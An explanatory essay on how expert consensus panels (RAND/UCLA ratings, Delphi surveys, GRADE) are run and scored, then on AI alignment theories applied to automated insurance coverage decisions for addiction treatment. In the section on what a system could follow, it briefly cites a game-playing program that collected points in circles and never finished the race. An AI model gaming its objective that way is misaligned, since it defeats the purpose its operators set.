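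Experienced panellists rate 150–200 scenarios an hour, or one about every 20 seconds, so some mistakes are likely. A Spanish heart panel in 1996 found 90 possible inconsistencies among some 2,000 scenarios. When the panel met again, it changed some classifications, almost always to more favourable ones.

At a one- or two-day meeting, each panellist receives a sheet showing their own ratings and those of the whole group. A moderator directs the discussion to the scenarios with the widest spread of ratings and tries to find out whether the panellists really disagree or have misunderstood the scenario, without pressing for consensus. In the residential case, low raters might have pictured a patient who is managing at work despite depression, while high raters pictured one who cannot get out of bed. The panel can then split the scenario in two. After the discussion, each panellist rates every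 scenario again individually.

The panel meeting changes the results. McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996), in *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness*, followed a Dutch heart panel through two rounds of rating 1,126 scenarios. Agreement rose. Most classifications stayed the same, but many equivocal ones became definite. The researchers took this as a sign that panellists used the method logically. But group pressure could also increase agreement, so it helps to keep the ratings from before the meeting.

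The final classification depends on the median of the second ratings and on whether the panel disagreed:

- appropriate: a median of 7–9, without disagreement;
- inappropriate: a median of 1–3, without disagreement;
- uncertain: a median of 4–6, or any median with disagreement.

A panel with an even number of members can have a median rating of 6.5. Researchers usually count this as appropriate, which favours the physician's discretion, but some count it as uncertain.

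### Care that doctors must offer

RAND's researchers later added a stricter rating, which they called necessity. It is a clinical judgement, not the contractual test of medical necessity. The panel rates necessity only for scenarios that it has already classified as appropriate. Care is necessary in RAND's sense when it meets four conditions:

1. it is appropriate;
2. failing to offer it would be improper care;
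3. it has a reasonable chance of helping the patient;
4. the likely benefit is not small.

The panellists again rate each scenario from 1 to 9, and a scenario passes if the median is at least 7 and there is no disagreement. Brook described care that passes as so clearly right that a doctor would think it unethical not to provide it, though a patient may still refuse it.

Care can be appropriate without being necessary, as residential treatment could be if intensive outpatient treatment would help the patient nearly as much. A payer that covered only what a RAND panel rated necessary would refuse a lot of care that the same panel thought worth giving, while one that covered everything appropriate would pay for some low-risk procedures that are unlikely to help. Insurance contracts seldom mention either standard, so anyone who compares a payer's decisions with a panel's ratings has to say which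 scale they are using.

Neither scale is enough to decide whether a treatment should be covered. Fitch and colleagues argue that physicians should first judge whether a treatment is effective, and that patients, consumers and payers should then join them in discussing whether to make it available.

### Measuring disagreement

By the usual test, a panel of nine disagrees if at least three members rate the scenario 1–3 and at least three rate it 7–9. This test is easy to apply, but it treats a 3 and a 4 as very different and does not adapt well to other panel sizes. Researchers in Madrid therefore developed a continuous measure, the interpercentile range adjusted for symmetry (IPRAS), which works in four steps.

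1. Find the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings. The distance between them is the interpercentile range (IPR).
2. Find the midpoint between the two percentiles. Its distance from 5, the centre of the scale, is the asymmetry index (AI).
3. Calculate the threshold: IPRAS = 2.35 + (1.5 × AI).
4. The panel disagrees if the IPR is greater than the IPRAS.

The threshold rises as the ratings move away from the centre. Even a moderate spread around 5 puts members on opposite sides of the question, while the same spread around 8 leaves most of them on the same side. The researchers chose the constants 2.35 and 1.5 because these best reproduced the results of the count.

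Suppose two panels rate residential treatment for the patient in the example. Both have a median of 7.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3, 4, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 |
| Median | 7 | 7 |
| Members rating 1–3 | 1 | 3 |
| Members rating 7–9 | 6 | 5 |
| Disagreement by the count? | No | Yes |
| 30th and 70th percentiles | 6.4 and 7.6 | 3.8 and 7.6 |
| IPR | 1.2 | 3.8 |
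| Midpoint of the percentiles | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| AI | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| IPRAS | 5.35 | 3.40 |
| Disagreement by the IPRAS? | No | Yes |
| Classification | Appropriate | Uncertain |

The percentiles follow the convention in Microsoft Excel, which the Madrid researchers used. With nine ratings in ascending order, the 30th percentile lies four-tenths of the way from the third rating to the fourth. In Panel B those ratings are 3 and 5, so the 30th percentile is 3.8. This convention also reproduces the manual's worked examples.

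Panel B is close to the threshold for disagreement. If one of the two members who gave a 3 had given a 4, there would be no disagreement by either the count or the formula, as the IPR would fall to 3.2 and the IPRAS would rise to 3.85. Residential treatment would then be classified as appropriate.

The two tests occasionally conflict. In one of the manual's examples, half of a 12-member panel rated a scenario 1–3 and the other half rated it 6–8, but only two members rated it above 6. The count requires four members at each extreme for a panel of that size, so it shows no disagreement. The formula does show disagreement, because the IPR of 3.70 just exceeds the threshold of 3.63. Across an initial 5,566 scenarios, the tests gave different results for 96, or fewer than 2%. Some older definitions of agreement were much stricter. Under one of them, a panel of nine disagreed whenever at least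 one rating fell in each extreme third of the scale, which would make Panel A's result uncertain too.

A panel's rating of "uncertain" can mean that most members saw little difference between benefit and harm, or that some were strongly in favour and others strongly against. A program that records "uncertain" as "criterion not met" treats disagreement among experts as grounds for denial, even though the panel did not reject the treatment.

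### Whether a second panel would agree

If a panel's consensus reflects the views of its profession, a second panel from the same profession should reach roughly the same conclusions. *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse* (Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues, 1998) tested this for coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and for hysterectomy. Specialty societies nominated experts, and the researchers used stratified random sampling to form three nine-member panels for each procedure, each with a similar mix of specialties. The panels for each procedure then independently rated the same scenarios.

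| Judgement | Agreement between pairs of panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure inappropriate or not | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Heart procedure necessary or not | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate or not | 70–88% | 0.51 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement of 95% can be less impressive than it sounds, because chance alone may produce most of it. A kappa of 0.52 alongside 95% agreement implies that chance would have produced about 90% agreement, presumably because the panels considered few of the heart scenarios inappropriate. For the necessity ratings, chance would have produced only about 55% agreement, so agreement above 90% is much stronger evidence of consensus.

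The heart panels therefore agreed more about which patients must be offered the procedure than about which patients should not have it. Only these panels rated necessity, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of care. If it does, panel ratings will be a firmer basis for accusing a payer of refusing essential treatment than for accusing a doctor of giving useless treatment.

The differences grew when the researchers applied the ratings to patients who had actually had the procedures. Depending on which panel's criteria they used, the share of cases that counted as inappropriate varied by 100% (for example, from 10% to 20%), and the share that counted as necessary varied by 20%. Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the method is useful for comparing populations, but that its criteria "should not by themselves be used to direct care for individual patients". Prior authorization is a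 decision about an individual patient, so automating it from panel ratings alone goes against their advice.

Fitch and colleagues suspect that panels are most reliable when they have solid trials and fairly objective outcomes to judge by. The evidence was much stronger for heart procedures than for hysterectomy. Two panels on residential addiction treatment might well disagree with each other more than the heart panels did, since a good outcome there includes a stable home and employment as well as abstinence.

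### How the choice of panellists changes the ratings

Clinicians tend to rate a procedure more favourably if they perform it themselves. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) examined 22 comparisons of individuals within groups and 30 comparisons between groups. Specialty was the only participant characteristic with a well-supported effect, and there was no clear pattern by country. The review also found that people subject to a set of performance criteria judged those criteria more harshly than other people did, which may also apply when physicians assess a payer's rules.

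*Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, 1995) compared how two nine-member panels rated spinal manipulation for back pain. One panel was all chiropractors, and the other mixed chiropractors and medical doctors. The all-chiropractor panel was more likely to rate manipulation appropriate, an example of the specialty effect. But even that panel rated more scenarios inappropriate than appropriate, so its members were not simply endorsing their own profession.

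Self-interest may explain some of the effect, but specialists may also know more about who benefits, or remember their successes better than the patients who never came back. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using the ratings alone. Hutchings and Raine prefer panels with several specialties because they can consider a wider range of opinion.

Panel B shows how much the result can depend on who is on the panel. Suppose that the five members who gave ratings of 7 or more work in residential programmes, and that the four who gave 5 or less treat outpatients. A panel made up only of people like the first five would probably have called residential treatment appropriate, while one made up only of people like the other four would probably have called it inappropriate, and each could have reported a consensus.

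Non-clinicians make less difference than one might expect, though the evidence is thin. Holbrook (2007) assembled 17 people, including physicians, pharmacists, patients, patient advocates, managers of drug plans and representatives of the pharmaceutical industry, to rate treatment in 72 scenarios about muscle and joint problems. Their ratings agreed significantly with experts' scores. But the group included clinicians and discussed the cases as a group, so the result does not reveal how patients or plan managers would have voted by themselves. (Whether such groups should have a vote is a separate question from what clinicians believe.)

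Patients serve on some RAND-style panels. *Planning and Reporting Effective Web-Based RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Panels* reviewed 12 online panels and found that five included patients or people living with the condition. Five of the 12 did not report how they found or recruited their members, so readers cannot check those panels for the effects described here.

### Delphi surveys and their thresholds

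A Delphi survey is a cheaper way to ask many experts. RAND developed the technique in the 1950s for forecasting. The organisers send experts a questionnaire to answer anonymously, report the results to them, and ask again until opinions converge or stop changing. The RAND/UCLA method adapts this procedure by adding a meeting and does not aim for convergence.

A report that a Delphi survey "reached consensus" is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold for consensus. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* examined 287 studies, of which 81% defined consensus as a percentage of participants in agreement. The most common cutoffs were 70% (87 studies), 80% (67) and 75% (49). The studies also differed over whether "agreement" meant choosing one point on the scale or any of several neighbouring points. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, which compares earlier reviews,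 records cutoffs from 20% to 100%.

These choices would change the result for Panel A. Six of its nine members (67%) rated residential treatment 7 or higher, so the treatment misses a 70% threshold even though the RAND rules classify it as appropriate. If the organisers also count the member who rated it 6, agreement rises to 78%, which meets a threshold of 70% or 75% but not 80%. Panel B's agreement is 56% either way, which is below all three thresholds.

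Organisers who set the threshold for consensus after seeing the answers can decide whether the result counts as consensus. One review in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* found that about 89% of studies had defined consensus in advance, but three other reviews put the figure between 43% and 47%.

Good Delphi studies also report the items on which experts did not agree. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* describes a British survey that set its consensus threshold at 85% beforehand and sent items with 70–85% agreement back for another round. The survey reported the items that never reached the threshold as areas of divergence. Those items would be as useful as the agreed ones to someone checking a payer's rule, because they show where there is no professional consensus for the rule to contradict.

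### GRADE and the place of values and cost

RAND panellists leave out cost and combine everything else in a single number. The same 4 for residential treatment could come from a panellist who doubts that it works or from one who believes it works but doesn't think it justifies separating patients from their children for weeks.

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating evidence and making recommendations, and its evidence-to-decision framework separates the considerations behind a recommendation. For each question about the treatment, a panel records its judgement, the research behind it and any further considerations. *Evidence-to-decision frameworks*, a review of such tools, counts 12 criteria in GRADE's version, including the size of the benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, people's values, resources, equity, acceptability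 and feasibility.

The form reproduced in *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* includes a question about whether people differ in how much they value the main outcomes, or whether this is uncertain. In the residential case, a panel might answer that they differ greatly. Some patients would accept almost any disruption for a better chance of avoiding another relapse, while others would not leave a job or a child. The panel could then recommend offering both programmes and letting the patient choose. A payer could still object to the cost, but could not claim that the panel had found outpatient care better for everyone.

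Under GRADE, panels must also state whose decision they are informing. *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework for health system* has separate lists of criteria for different types of decision, including clinical recommendations from an individual's perspective, clinical recommendations from a population's perspective, and coverage decisions. The lists overlap heavily, but two panels could reach different recommendations from the same trials because one was advising a patient and the other an insurer.

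*Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations for the Appropriate Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a guideline on childhood allergies, explains that its panel set the strength of each recommendation by considering all of GRADE's criteria together, including cost-effectiveness and feasibility. A weak recommendation in such a guideline may therefore reflect cost as well as clinical considerations. A strong GRADE recommendation does not measure the same thing as a RAND rating of 8, and a payer that cites a GRADE recommendation as evidence of clinical appropriateness should first check what the panel wrote about cost.

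Showing clinicians information about values and costs may not change how they rate treatments. *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness* describes two RAND-style panels on spinal manipulation and mobilisation that met again after more than two years. The organisers presented research on patients' preferences and on cost-effectiveness, then asked the panellists to rate the scenarios again. For back pain, the panellists changed eight of 8,100 ratings in response to the preference research and three in response to the cost research. For neck pain, they changed 162 of 8,184 and none, respectively. The research may have given them little reason to change, or they may have kept rating benefit against harm as they had learned to do. Either way, a payer cannot assume that a clinical panel has taken account of cost just because it has seen the figures.

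### When the consensus is wrong or the profession is divided

Experts can agree about a treatment and be wrong, as later research showed with the breast cancer transplants described earlier. Panels also rely on the evidence available at the time, so their ratings go out of date as techniques change and new trials report results.

Some evidence suggests that panels anticipate later research well. Shekelle, Chassin and Park (1998), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria*, re-examined a panel's ratings of carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear the neck arteries, from 1984. Only one randomised trial existed at the time, and six more followed. The trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios and refuted none. But those scenarios covered only about 30% of the operations that surgeons had performed in 1981, and the trials did not test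 the panel's ratings for the rest.

Professional standards may also conflict, as they did for surgery to treat abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling in the body's largest artery that can burst. A nine-member RAND panel from several specialties rated 782 scenarios. At about the same time, a joint council of two vascular surgery societies issued guidelines that differed markedly from the panel's ratings.

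Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, examined why the RAND panel and the societies disagreed by comparing the panel's three vascular surgeons with its six other physicians. The surgeons' appropriateness ratings averaged 5.1 and the others' 4.5. The gap was wider on necessity, which the panel rated for 221 scenarios, with averages of 6.8 and 5.8. The surgeons also agreed more closely with the societies' guidelines. Herrin and colleagues concluded that the split within the panel explained its disagreement with the societies, and that a panel's summary ratings can hide such a split.

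Both documents were professional consensus in the ordinary sense. A surgeon appealing a denial could cite the societies, and the payer could cite the panel. A law like California's SB 855, which defers to specialty associations, would have favoured the surgeons if it had covered surgery. Deferring to surgeons might be right, because they see the results of the operation first-hand, but it might also favour the people who are paid to operate. The ratings show roughly how much the groups disagreed. Determining which group was right would require comparing outcomes among patients who did and did not have surgery, and even that would not settle how much risk is worth taking.

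The objection that consensus reflects self-interest is therefore partly correct, but it supports publishing who voted for what more than it supports ignoring panels. Without a panel, the payer's medical policy team makes the judgement instead, and it has its own financial interest and usually publishes no votes.

### What to record

A finding such as "experts consider residential treatment appropriate" is too vague to check a payer's criteria against. To serve as a benchmark, it needs a record that shows what the experts considered and lets others recompute the result. The entries below are for the invented Panel B.

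| Item | Entry for Panel B | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Five clinicians from residential programmes and four who treat outpatients; who nominated them; their conflicts of interest | A panel of one specialty could pass for the whole profession |
| Date | The dates of the meeting and of the last literature search | A payer could face criticism for departing from advice that newer trials have overturned |
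| Scenario | Withdrawal over, severe depression as defined in the list, two relapses after outpatient care, drug use at home; residential compared with intensive outpatient treatment | Someone could apply the result to patients the panel never considered |
| Question | Benefit against harm, with cost excluded; appropriateness, not necessity | A reader could mistake "worth doing" for "must be offered" |
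| Spread of ratings | 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, with the ratings from before the meeting | A median of 7 would look like approval |
| Rule | Disagreement by both the count and the IPRAS | Nobody could tell whether "uncertain" came from the votes or from an unusual definition |

A system that stores only a panel's final score can lose the record of whether its members agreed. The University of Pennsylvania's *Appropriateness Rating Process* (2018), which adapts the RAND method, gives a scenario a score of 5 when most members' ratings deviate from the median, and labels it "May Be Appropriate (with Disagreement)". A scenario can also score 5 because the panel agrees that benefit and harm are evenly balanced. If a database stores the score without the label, nobody can tell these scenarios apart. Storing all nine ratings takes little extra space and lets researchers apply a different threshold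 later without reconvening the panel.

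## Choosing what the system should follow when people disagree

When a panel splits over residential treatment, as the hypothetical Panel B did, the payer's software still has to recommend something for the next patient. Even a unanimous panel wouldn't settle the question, because panellists don't consider cost. Somebody has to choose what the software should follow when patients, clinicians, the payer, and the members and employers who fund the plan want different things.

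Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act on human goals and values, have debated this choice in general terms. They write mostly about chatbots, robots and future systems, but many of their arguments also apply to coverage decisions.

### Six things a system could follow

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things a system could follow to "do what people want": instructions, intentions, the preferences people's behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and well informed, interests, and values. The paper deals mainly with one person and one system, but a coverage decision involves at least four parties, so there are at least 24 possible targets. The entries below apply these targets to the adult in the earlier example, who has relapsed twice after outpatient care and lives with someone who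 uses drugs.

| Target | Payer | Patient | Clinician | Premium payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions: what the person says | Refuse anyone who has not tried intensive outpatient treatment | Approve the bed | Approve the request as written | None given |
| Intentions: what the person means | Keep beds for people who cannot manage with less | Avoid a third relapse | Get the patient away from drugs at home | Have cover for serious illness at a bearable price |
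| Revealed preferences: what behaviour suggests | Refuse, if it usually refused such requests | Residential care, judging by the application | Residential care, judging by past referrals | Low spending, if they chose the cheapest plan |
| Informed preferences: what the person would want with full information | Whichever programme costs less once relapses are counted | Whichever programme works better, allowing for time away from home | Whichever programme worked for similar patients | Whatever they would choose if they knew their own risk of addiction |
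| Interests: what is good for the person | Solvency and contracts with employers | Recovery, a safe home, a job | Patients who do well, and fees if the clinician works at the facility | Affordable premiums, and care if they fall ill |
| Values: what the person thinks right | Treating similar requests alike | Helping the people at greatest risk | Putting the patient first | Sharing a common fund fairly |

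Hand-written rules usually follow the payer's instructions, and a model trained on past decisions follows the payer's revealed preferences. Both are weak targets, even for the payer. A system that follows instructions literally can defeat their purpose. In Gabriel's example, researchers trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game, and it circled to collect points and never finished the race. The medical policy team may have added its condition to save beds for people who need them, but the condition defeats that aim if it excludes someone whose home makes outpatient care unsafe.

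Revealed preferences are weak in a different way, because people adapt to what they expect to get. Clinicians who have had many requests for residential care refused may stop making them. A model trained on the remaining requests would treat low demand as low need. Informed preferences correct some of these errors, but someone has to decide what the person would want with better information, and well-informed people can still want things that harm others.

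Gabriel finds more agreement about interests, since most people accept that health, shelter and security are good for a person. But knowing everyone's interests does not tell a payer how to weigh one member's recovery against another's premium. That requires values, which Gabriel prefers as a target because they can include rights and fairness as well as welfare. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and proposes defining them as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else. A payer could apply this definition by asking clinicians what decided their last 20 placements and why those factors mattered.

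Reasonable people will keep disagreeing about values, so Gabriel argues that developers should look for a fair way to choose principles instead of trying to find the true ones. One way is to find principles that people already accept for different reasons. Everyone in the example might agree that nobody should go through dangerous withdrawal at home, the clinician because it is unsafe and the payer because emergencies are expensive. But Gabriel warns that shared words can hide disagreement, as "medically necessary" does.

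Another way is to ask what people would choose without knowing their own position in society, which the philosopher John Rawls called choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Buying insurance is a little like this, because most people choose a plan before they know which illnesses they will have. Someone who might turn out to be either the patient or a healthy member would probably want residential care covered in some doubtful cases, but not at any price. The thought experiment rules out the most selfish answers, but it doesn't produce a number. Gabriel's remaining way is to decide democratically, through discussion and voting.

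### When the contract runs out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objectives that developers give AI systems to incomplete contracts, which economists have long studied. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes time and money, and a court may be unable to verify some of the facts. Developers face similar limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard badly specified objectives as routine and largely unavoidable.

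A worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room will walk around a vase standing in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention it. Courts, customs and the worker's own sense of shame supply an implied term against breaking things. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such term and knocks the vase over.

The payer's added condition could cause the same kind of accident. Suppose the only intensive outpatient programme within reach has a six-month waiting list. A sensible reviewer would see that the policy team did not mean to leave the patient untreated for six months, but software that checks only whether the patient has tried the programme would mark the condition "not met".

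Parties sometimes leave a contract term open on purpose, expecting a third party with better information to define it later. An insurance contract can leave "necessary" undefined in this way, for external reviewers and courts to interpret case by case. Software that fixes the meaning in advance removes some of that flexibility, although a patient can still appeal. Economists have also found that a party may keep a contract vague for strategic reasons, so some gaps in insurance contracts may be there to benefit one side.

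When no written rule can cover every case, someone needs the authority to decide the rest. In economists' models of a jointly used asset, such as a firm, that authority should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect the joint result. By analogy, this favours the treating clinician, who sees things that forms don't record. But the clinician may work for a facility that has a financial interest in filling the bed. An external reviewer has less to gain from the decision, but also knows less about the patient.

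According to the same literature, paying teachers for their pupils' test scores can draw effort away from creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. A payer can easily measure decision speed and averted spending, but harm from a wrong refusal may appear months later in another hospital's records. A payer that rewards its vendor for speed and savings may therefore get worse decisions than one that rewards neither.

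The comparison with the vase is limited because nearly everyone agrees that the worker should not break it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to learn how a community would judge an action, but the community in a coverage dispute consists of insurers, clinicians and patients, who judge the same refusal differently.

### The norms of a reviewer's job

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a system should follow something narrower, the standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them. On this view, a payer would ask what makes a good coverage reviewer before asking what any of the four parties prefers.

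Few people dispute that a program that reviews requests should apply the plan's terms, consider the individual patient, treat similar cases alike and give reasons. A program that helps clinicians write requests has a role closer to an advocate's, so it can properly stress the facts that favour the patient. The two programs could support different conclusions about the same request even if both were doing their jobs well.

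The role also affects how developers should collect training data. Tan and colleagues point out that people who rate AI outputs usually judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for example whether it is helpful, and seldom report what they personally want. A clinician who labels old requests can answer "Would I want this for my patient?" or "Does this meet the plan's definition?", and the answers may differ. If half the clinicians answer one question and half the other, the developer will mistake differences caused by a badly worded question for disagreement about care.

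But the role of reviewer is also in dispute. Insurers see the reviewer as a check on waste, while many patients see an obstacle between them and their doctor. Tan and colleagues expect stakeholders to negotiate such conflicts and suggest that, without an actual agreement, a system could follow the norms people would hypothetically have agreed to. They add that each party can use its own system where people's choices hardly affect one another. This is rarely possible in insurance, because members share the cost. If a plan let each member pick a strict or a generous reviewer, people who expected to need treatment would pick the generous one, and premiums for that option would rise.

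### One answer, several answers or a lottery

Tan and colleagues would have the parties agree on a standard. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways to build a system that keeps the disagreement visible instead. Here they are applied to the residential case:

- *Overton pluralism.* The system gives every reasonable answer. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a public finds acceptable.) It would tell the reviewer that residential care is reasonable because of the two relapses and the unsafe home, and that intensive outpatient care is reasonable because the patient has not tried it.
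- *Steerable pluralism.* The system faithfully adopts whichever perspective its operator selects. It would apply the ASAM Criteria to a Californian insurer's request and a self-insured employer's own definition to the next one.
- *Distributional pluralism.* The system gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of clinicians would choose residential care, it would recommend residential care 70% of the time.

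A payer should not use a distributional model to decide requests. If the system drew each answer independently from a 70/30 split, two identical patients would receive different recommendations 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Sorensen and colleagues themselves say that such randomness is undesirable where a system's behaviour needs tight control. A distributional model could still help a payer predict how a rating panel would divide, and so identify contested requests.

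Overton pluralism suits advice to a human reviewer. It does not work for the final decision, because the payer must either fund the bed or refuse. It also requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and a loose standard can give a fringe opinion the same standing as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest showing how much support each answer has. Developers once had to combine several models to produce this range of answers, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do it.

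Steerable pluralism fits the law best because different patients' requests already fall under different criteria, but it is hard to check that the system has adopted the criteria it was given. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how language models follow different organisations' decision policies. In one domain, it found that models reached similar accuracy but differed greatly in how well they followed the organisation's process. A payer that checked only the final answers could miss that its system was applying another organisation's priorities.

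Common training methods tend to hide disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues note that training on human ratings usually assumes an average preference and treats variation as noise. They also report early evidence that this training makes models' answers less representative of the range of answers in a population.

### Asking the public

Developers can also ask people which principles a system should follow. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) did this with about 1,000 Americans in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They built on constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model learns from a written list of principles, called a constitution.

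*C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write such lists, describes the procedure Huang and colleagues used. They used a voting system to gather guidelines for AI behaviour from the public and select among them. They then grouped the selected guidelines, rewrote them by hand as principles, trained a model on those principles and evaluated it. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares alignment with legal reasoning, the model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

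The experiment shows that public input need not make a model worse, but it is weaker evidence that the public's principles would settle a dispute like the one over the bed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cautions that the procedure amounts to a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The organisers also have discretion when they rewrite participants' statements. If participants supported "don't deny people care they need", an editor could change it to "when in doubt, choose the higher level of care" or "give reasons for every refusal", and only the first would change the result for the patient. Even a well-drafted principle helps only if the model interprets it consistently.

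A health plan that copied the procedure would also have to decide whom to invite. A sample of the whole public would include few people who have needed addiction treatment and many who will never pay into the plan.

### A vote with two results

Suppose a plan invites 100 patients, 50 clinicians and 200 premium payers to vote on the rule "when in doubt, choose the higher level of care".

| Group | For | Against | Share in favour |
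|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Clinicians | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| Premium payers | 70 | 130 | 35% |
| Everyone | 195 | 155 | 56% |

The same votes can pass or defeat the rule, depending on how the plan counts them. The rule passes by 195 to 155 if the plan pools the votes, but fails if the plan requires a majority in every group, because most premium payers oppose it.

The argument for pooling is that it treats people equally, because each person's vote counts the same. Gabriel adds that under majority voting more people tend to live under rules they have endorsed, and that a vote can make a rule legitimate in a way that good arguments alone cannot. But the result depends on how many people the organisers chose to include from each group. If support within each group stayed the same, the rule would lose once the plan invited more than 333 premium payers. With 400 of them, the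 count would be 265 for and 285 against. Most members of a real plan are not seeking addiction treatment, so a random sample of members would probably contain far more people like the premium payers than like the patients.

Requiring a majority in every group removes this sensitivity to numbers. It also protects the people a rule burdens from having others impose it on them. Tan and colleagues defend vetoes in some cases, such as letting copyright holders block a majority that would benefit from free copies of their work. They draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that people should live under principles nobody could reasonably reject.

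But whether a rule survives a group veto depends on how the organisers define the groups. Patients usually pay premiums too, so the plan could count patients and premium payers together as members. Then 160 of 300 members (53%) and 70% of clinicians would support the rule, and it would pass. A veto also favours the payer's current practice. If everyone who voted against the rule supported its opposite, "when in doubt, choose the lower level of care", the opposite rule would have the support of 10% of patients, 30% of clinicians and 65% of premium payers. It would fail too, and the software would keep its current setting, which nobody voted for.

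Both procedures ignore how much is at stake for each voter. A utilitarian would add up gains and losses instead. Under a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, if each person's preferences and the system's meet certain conditions of rationality, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then it must maximise a weighted sum:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

U₁ is the first person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for them, and w₁ is the weight it receives. Suppose the rule gives each of the 100 patients 10 units of utility and takes 1 unit from each of the 200 premium payers. With equal weights, and leaving clinicians out, the total is 1,000 − 200 = 800, so the plan should adopt the rule. If each premium payer lost 6 units instead, the total would be −200 and the plan should not adopt it. Tan and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure different people's utility on one scale,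 and neither the theorem nor the votes provide the units.

They also discuss giving more weight to the people a decision could harm most, partly because those people tend to know more about the harm. This favours the patients, who risk relapse while premium payers risk money. It favours them less clearly if higher premiums would force some members to drop their insurance.

The group totals are more useful than either verdict because they show where to negotiate. Premium payers might accept the higher level of care for 14 days, followed by a new assessment. The ballot should have stated how much the rule would add to the premium, because that partly determines whether their objection is reasonable in Scanlon's sense. The plan should also set the groups, the voting rule and the default before anyone votes, so that the organisers cannot choose a procedure to get the answer they want.

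### What a vote can justify

Some researchers argue that letting experts choose a system's values imposes those values on everyone else, and that a democratic procedure would avoid this. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the argument and find that its defenders must establish four claims:

1. people can be coerced through the constraints that others build into an AI system;
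2. this coercion would be unjustified;
3. a democratic procedure would justify it;
4. a procedure led by experts could neither prevent nor justify it.

The first claim depends on whether people can go elsewhere. If a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat, its user can buy the meat in person or switch to another assistant, so nobody has been coerced. A patient whose employer offers only one plan has fewer alternatives and may be unable to pay for a residential stay out of pocket. An insurer could answer that refusing to pay is not coercion, since the patient is still free to have the treatment. But the patient has already paid premiums in return for a promise of necessary care, which weakens that answer.

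Steingrüber and Baum raise two difficulties for the third claim. Any voting procedure rests on values, such as equality, that some participants might reject. And people who disagree deeply may agree only on principles too weak to decide anything. For example, "Consider the patient's circumstances" might win a majority in all three groups without settling the dispute over the bed.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) takes the first difficulty further, arguing that a fair process moves the problem from finding the right values to defining fairness. This is true, as the two results of the vote illustrate, but the move can still help because people who will never agree about residential treatment may agree on a procedure before they know whom it will favour. Statute and contract also already give some people authority over a health plan's criterion, and no vote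 among members could release a Californian insurer from SB 855.

### What experts can settle

The strongest reason to defer to clinicians is that much of the dispute is about facts. Clinicians know more than most voters about which patients relapse and what happens to them afterward, and a formal rating panel makes clinicians consider the evidence before they answer.

Supporters of voting sometimes reply with Condorcet's jury theorem. It shows that a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, provided they judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right about 65% of the time, and among 101 about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a large group is almost certainly wrong. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters rarely meet the theorem's conditions, and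 that experts can use it too by voting among themselves. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions of value that have no correct answer.

"When in doubt, choose the higher level of care" mixes both kinds of question, and a little decision theory separates them. Let *p* be the probability that this patient needs residential care, meaning that they would relapse without it and recover with it. Let *L* be the harm of refusing a bed to someone who needs it, and *K* the cost of funding one for someone who does not. Refusing has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, and approving has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *K*. Approval is the better choice when

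*p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*).

If a wrong refusal is four times as bad as a wasted bed, the payer should approve whenever *p* is above 20%. If the two errors are equally bad, it should approve only when *p* is above 50%. The rule on the ballot amounts to a threshold below 50%, but it does not specify the exact figure.

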